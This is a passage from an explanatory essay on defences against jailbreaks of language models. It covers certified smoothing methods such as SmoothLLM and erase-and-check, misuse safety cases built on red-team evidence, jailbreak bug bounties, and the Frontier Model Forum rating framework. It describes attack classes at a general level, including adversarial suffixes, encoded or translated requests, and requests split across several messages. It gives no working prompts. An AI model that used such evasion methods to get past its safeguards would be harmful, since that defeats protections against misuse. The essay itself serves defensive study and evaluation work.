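The formula is the same as the one for the distance to a flat boundary, but it holds for a boundary of any shape. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, p is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence, and the certified radius is 2.75σ. The shape doesn't matter because the certificate applies to the vote over noisy copies, and the original classifier may still make an error right next to the input.

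Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone. More noise increases the radius but hides more of the picture. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, one smoothed classifier was right on 67% of ordinary images and certifiably right on 49% when changes of up to 0.5 were allowed. For changes of up to 3.0, the classifier with the best choice of noise was right on 44% of ordinary images and certifiably right on 12%.

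### Adapting the method to prompts

A character can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can, so methods for prompts randomly change or delete characters or tokens. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and combines the model's responses. The method relies on the paper's finding that automatically generated attacks often stop working after a few such changes.

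*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) contains the formal certificate for this method. It assumes that the adversarial suffix is k-unstable, which means that the attack fails whenever at least k of the suffix's characters change. If a is the chance that the attack fails on one randomly changed copy, the chance that it fails on at least half of N copies is

Σ C(N,t) · a^t · (1 − a)^(N−t), summed from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N.

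Suppose a prompt has 100 characters, the last 40 are the adversarial suffix, and each of 11 copies has 10 random characters changed. On average, four of the changes fall in the suffix. If two changes to the suffix are enough to stop the attack (k = 2), it has a 96% chance of failing on each copy, and the vote is practically certain to stop it. If five are needed (k = 5), it has only a 36% chance of failing on each copy, and the vote stops it 17% of the time. Voting amplifies whichever outcome is more likely on a single copy, so a small error in k can turn a near-certain defence into one that usually fails.

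*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) argues that the assumption rarely holds in practice. In its tests, attack success declined exponentially as more characters changed, without a sudden fall to zero. The paper therefore assumes only that an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε after k changes. In the example with k = 2, an ε of 20% reduces the chance that the attack fails on any one copy to about 77%, and the vote still stops the attack 98% of the time.

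This assumption is more believable, but the values come from experiments with two known attack methods, so the result applies to attacks about as fragile as those. A jailbreak in ordinary English may still be readable after ten typing errors, and the proof does not cover it. Cohen and colleagues' certificate and erase-and-check avoid this limitation because they restrict only the size of the attack.

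*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that separates the fixed part of a prompt from the part an attacker may change, and randomly deletes tokens from the second part. The method's certificate also restricts only the size of the change, covering every version with up to a given number of changed tokens.

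The general argument for random deletion is simple. If each copy keeps s of n tokens and the attacker has changed r, the share of copies that contain none of the changed tokens is

C(n − r, s) / C(n, s).

If each vote is based on five tokens kept from a 50-token input, and an attacker changes three of the 50, then 72% of the votes include no changed token. The attacker can therefore influence at most 28% of the votes, and can't reverse a decision supported by more than 78% of all votes. With seven changed tokens, the attacker can influence more than half of the votes, so even a unanimous decision can't be certified.

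Five tokens out of 50 often reveal little about what the user wants, so Cheng and colleagues train the language model to work with incomplete text. On Llama 3, they report that their method reduced the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2% and kept 94.1% of the model's usefulness on harmless tasks, compared with 74.3% for methods that change characters. The 1.2% was measured against particular attacks and is separate from the share of prompts with a certificate, which depends on the number of changes allowed.

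*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) proposes a certificate for whole conversations. The simplest way to combine the bounds for each turn is to add them, but the total quickly becomes too high to be informative. If the chance of failure is at most 1% in each turn, whatever came before, adding gives an upper limit of 50% over 50 turns. Multiplying the chances of getting through each turn safely gives a tighter limit of 1 − 0.99^50, which is still about 39.5%.

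### Attacks outside the certified set

These certificates cover small edits to a prompt that the base filter already recognises as harmful, but many successful jailbreaks aren't small edits. An indirect request like those Karne wrote, a translation or an encoded message needn't contain the blunt version of the request, so erasing parts of the prompt won't recover it. An attacker can also divide a request among several messages, none of which the base filter would flag.

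Erase-and-check can in principle cover longer additions. If an attacker leaves the request intact and adds up to 200 tokens on each side, it needs 201 × 201 = 40,401 checks. But it must then also block a long harmless document that quotes a harmful request, if deleting up to 200 tokens from each end would leave only the quoted request.

A certificate also preserves the base filter's mistakes. If the filter doesn't flag the plain request, erase-and-check guarantees nothing for it. The 92% and 100% that Kumar and colleagues report apply to prompts like those in AdvBench, most of which are blunt. On more technical requests, where the harm is less obvious, the certified rate would be the base filter's detection rate without an attack.

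Finally, each proof applies only to a particular filter and procedure. An attacker who can run a private copy of the model can remove the filter or change the weights, so the certificate no longer applies. For a hosted model, a certified filter could still be useful as part of a larger system. Automated suffix attacks are easy to generate in large numbers, and a proof that no 20-token suffix helps an attacker get past the filter would remove the need to test such suffixes one by one. But the proof would provide little evidence about whether a determined person could still get harmful help.

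### Arguing that the remaining risk is low

Developers who can't prove that a safeguard works may instead argue that misuse is unlikely enough to accept. Engineers call such a written argument a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the UK Ministry of Defence's definition, "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The developer of a weak model may argue that it lacks the ability to help with serious harm, but if a model has that ability, its developer has to argue that the safeguards are sufficient.

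Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through the second kind for a hypothetical developer. The developer wants to argue that the expected harm from its assistant stays below a threshold T, such as a number of deaths per year.

The evidence comes from a red team, people the developer pays to get past its safeguards. Experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. Each red-teamer then tries to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how many requests the model has fulfilled for that person after each hour of work. Graders score the answers from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would give without safeguards).

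Account bans would interrupt the experiment, so Clymer and colleagues propose measuring their effect separately. The red-teamers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A second team determines how much time to add by trying to get around the identity checks on new accounts.

The developer then combines these times with two other estimates. One is how likely a person is to succeed in causing harm after a given amount of work. The other is how much time people would be willing to spend. If w(t) is the share willing to spend time t, and s(t) is their chance of success, the expected number of successes among M people is

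M · Σ w(t) · s(t).

Safeguards reduce s(t) because attackers spend part of their time getting past them. As an invented example, suppose that 100 people a year attempt some attack, and that 90 would give up after a month and 10 after a year.

| | Chance of success after a month | Chance of success after a year | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 1% | 0.19 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 1% | 5% | 1.40 |
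| Safeguards that take two months to evade | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.54 |

The assistant adds 1.21 expected successes without safeguards and 0.35 with them, so the safeguards remove about 71% of the added risk. All of the remaining increase comes from the 10 most persistent people. To reduce it much further, the developer would need safeguards that delay attackers by many months, because another week or two of delay makes little difference to someone who has a year.

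AISI's figures for how long experts took to jailbreak a model can't, on their own, establish that a safeguard deters novices. Clymer and colleagues count something as a misuse attempt only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it. If a novice needed ten times as long as the experts who took six or seven hours, the jailbreak would take 60 to 70 hours, and many novices willing to spend two weeks would have that much time.

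### How the safety case handles a new attack

If a red-teamer finds a structural attack, it appears in the results like any other attack, as a sudden rise in the number of requests fulfilled. The case doesn't depend on knowing why the attack works. But an attack that nobody on the red team finds has no effect on the estimate, so the case holds only if the red team is at least as good as the attackers. Clymer and colleagues make this condition easier to meet by restricting the attackers to novices, defined as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer must argue separately that the assistant poses no risk when anyone else uses it.

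Structural attacks weaken that separate claim, because a skilled group may take months to develop one and then publish it in a form that a novice can copy in minutes. The safety case therefore continues after release. The red team keeps searching for new jailbreaks and watches for them on social media and black markets. The developer also has to estimate how much harm could occur over the next month if the safeguards suddenly stopped working, and to correct any problem within that time. The month is a placeholder for however long the developer expects to need.

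In the invented example, a complete failure would raise the expected successes from 0.54 to 1.40 per year, or by about 0.07 for each month it lasted. If that increase were acceptable, a new structural attack wouldn't invalidate the safety case, provided the developer fixed the vulnerability within a month. If the increase were unacceptable, the case would fail even before anyone found a jailbreak.

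A month is plenty of time for the hypothetical developer, which updates its models every 24 hours, to add examples to a filter's training data. But a month may be too short to redesign a safeguard whose structure is the problem. The developer would then have to restrict access until the new design was ready, as Clymer and colleagues accept in extreme cases. Someone who has already obtained dangerous instructions keeps them after the fix, so part of the harm may come later than the estimate assumes.

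Other parts of the safety case rest on judgement. The numbers of attackers, their patience and their chances of success come largely from expert surveys, and a tenfold error in any of them could matter more than the red-team result. The argument also holds only if the model behaves the same way after release as it did during the evaluation. Even so, the safety case addresses expected harm, which is the quantity that matters and which none of the certificates addresses. It also shows readers which estimates they would have to dispute to reject its conclusion.

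### Paying outsiders to look

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay people who report a weakness. In Clymer and colleagues' plan, the hypothetical developer pays for reported jailbreaks and also buys them on black markets when the price falls below what a novice might spend. These purchases would remove cheap jailbreaks from sale, but they might encourage people to produce more.

A successful submission is strong evidence that a safeguard can be broken, because the developer can reproduce it, but a lack of successful submissions is harder to interpret. In the test of Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers prototype, participants spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. If successes arrive at a constant average rate, the rule of three gives a 95% lower confidence limit of about 1,000 hours on the average time that people like these participants would need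 to find one. This limit doesn't apply to people with better tools or more experience, such as AISI's experts.

Bounties are well suited to finding structural weaknesses because participants can study a system's responses, revise their attacks and try ideas that no automated generator contains. How much of this they do depends on the bounty's rules. Adam Gleave and his co-author Rich Barton-Cooper, of the research training programme MATS, criticise bounties that run for only a month or two and cover a few specific types of attack. They want year-round bounties that cover many kinds of harm.

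They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks as of August 2026. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

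Google argues that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines. Gleave and Barton-Cooper disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Google's argument is more plausible for structural weaknesses, which may require a new design. But this is a reason to allow more time for a fix, and the company cannot start on one until it knows about the weakness.

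### Rating a jailbreak after someone finds it

A company that receives many jailbreak reports has to decide which jailbreaks to fix first. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, published Version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. It covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Forum is accepting comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

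The framework gives a jailbreak four ratings, each from 0 to 3. The first two measure severity, and the other two measure how likely people are to find and use the jailbreak.

| Rating | 0 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Gives no more help than existing tools or models | Makes the model about as capable in cyberattacks as it would be without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works across at least two unrelated kinds of attack without a redesign |
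| Ease of deployment | Needs continual guidance from a highly skilled person | Lets a novice automate an attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Takes great expense, privileged access or special infrastructure to find | Anyone can look it up |

The ratings add up to a final grade from low to critical. Capability gain also limits how high or low the final grade can be, so a jailbreak that offers nothing new can't become critical just because it is easy to use. A jailbreak rated 0 can still be harmful, and the Forum expects companies to deal with such cases through their ordinary policies.

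The framework is similar to one that Anthropic drafted with partner companies and published when it restored access to Claude Fable 5. SecurityBrief UK reports that Anthropic's version adds scores for capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponisation and discoverability. Tom's Hardware notes the resemblance but found no confirmation that Anthropic wrote the newer framework.

A rating requires a working jailbreak, so the framework provides no evidence about attacks that nobody has found. When someone finds a structural attack, the ratings could change quickly. Suppose a team spends months developing one, using accounts that the provider has exempted from bans. The attack might get 3 for capability gain but 0 for ease of discovery. If the team then published a version that anyone could copy, ease of discovery would rise to 3, although neither the model nor the attack had changed. Companies would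 have to anticipate that rise, because they have the most time to fix a weakness while few people know about it.

The framework also rates each jailbreak separately. If ten jailbreaks exploit one weakness, a company can close the reports one at a time without fixing it. Rating the weakness itself would be more useful for deciding whether to redesign a safeguard, though someone would first have to identify the weakness.

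Capability gain is measured against what attackers can already use, which changes as models improve. A jailbreak that unlocks help with overloading a website may score 0 because attackers can already buy that service or use a model with fewer safeguards. This makes sense for estimating how much harm one jailbreak adds, but it also lets a developer's rating improve because a competitor has released an equally capable model with weaker protection. If several companies reasoned this way, each could treat its own jailbreaks as unimportant because the others had the same problem.

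Business Standard reports that the Forum will test Version 1.0 on different jailbreaks before refining it. A good test would have several companies rate the same jailbreaks independently, since a shared scale is little use if their scores differ.

### What outsiders can check

An outsider can check a published proof by reading it, but safety cases, bounties and ratings rely on evidence that the developer usually controls. Gleave and Barton-Cooper describe bounty programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic that test safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons misuse. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the company grades each submission by criteria that the participant can't see. Anthropic's agreement bars participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without the company's express consent.

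Temporary secrecy makes sense because publishing a working jailbreak before the company fixes it would help people misuse the model. A permanent secrecy agreement, however, can prevent a researcher from reporting publicly that the company blocked one prompt but left the underlying weakness in place, which is what outsiders most need to know about structural attacks.

The agreements may also delay fixes at other companies. A jailbreak that exploits a common design is likely to work on several models, but Gleave and Barton-Cooper find it unclear whether a participant may report it to a second developer. The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing arrangement could help, but outsiders can't tell how much its members use it.

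Companies have little incentive to judge their own safeguards harshly, because a universal jailbreak is embarrassing and a written record that the company knew about it might help someone sue. Some researchers avoid the bounties because of the agreements that come with them, so a lack of reports may be partly due to low participation.

Anthropic's channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 has fewer restrictions. Anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic does not pay for reports. The company set up the channel after the US government reportedly suspended access to the model because of a suspected cyber jailbreak. Gleave and Barton-Cooper conclude that outside pressure, more than the severity of the risk, explains why the company's rules for cyber and for weapons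 differ.

Independent tests can partly make up for the lack of proof. Gray Swan publishes all its benchmark results but keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. Readers therefore have to trust that the items are representative.

Gleave and Barton-Cooper propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive jailbreaks, grade them by a public standard and notify every affected developer. Companies would have a limited time to respond before the researcher could publish. The clearinghouse would also release statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the fixes took. Computer security has worked in a similar way since 1988, when the CERT Coordination Center began passing reports of software flaws to the companies responsible.

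In July 2026, researchers at several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models into the same process. It is at an early stage and depends on AI developers choosing to take part.
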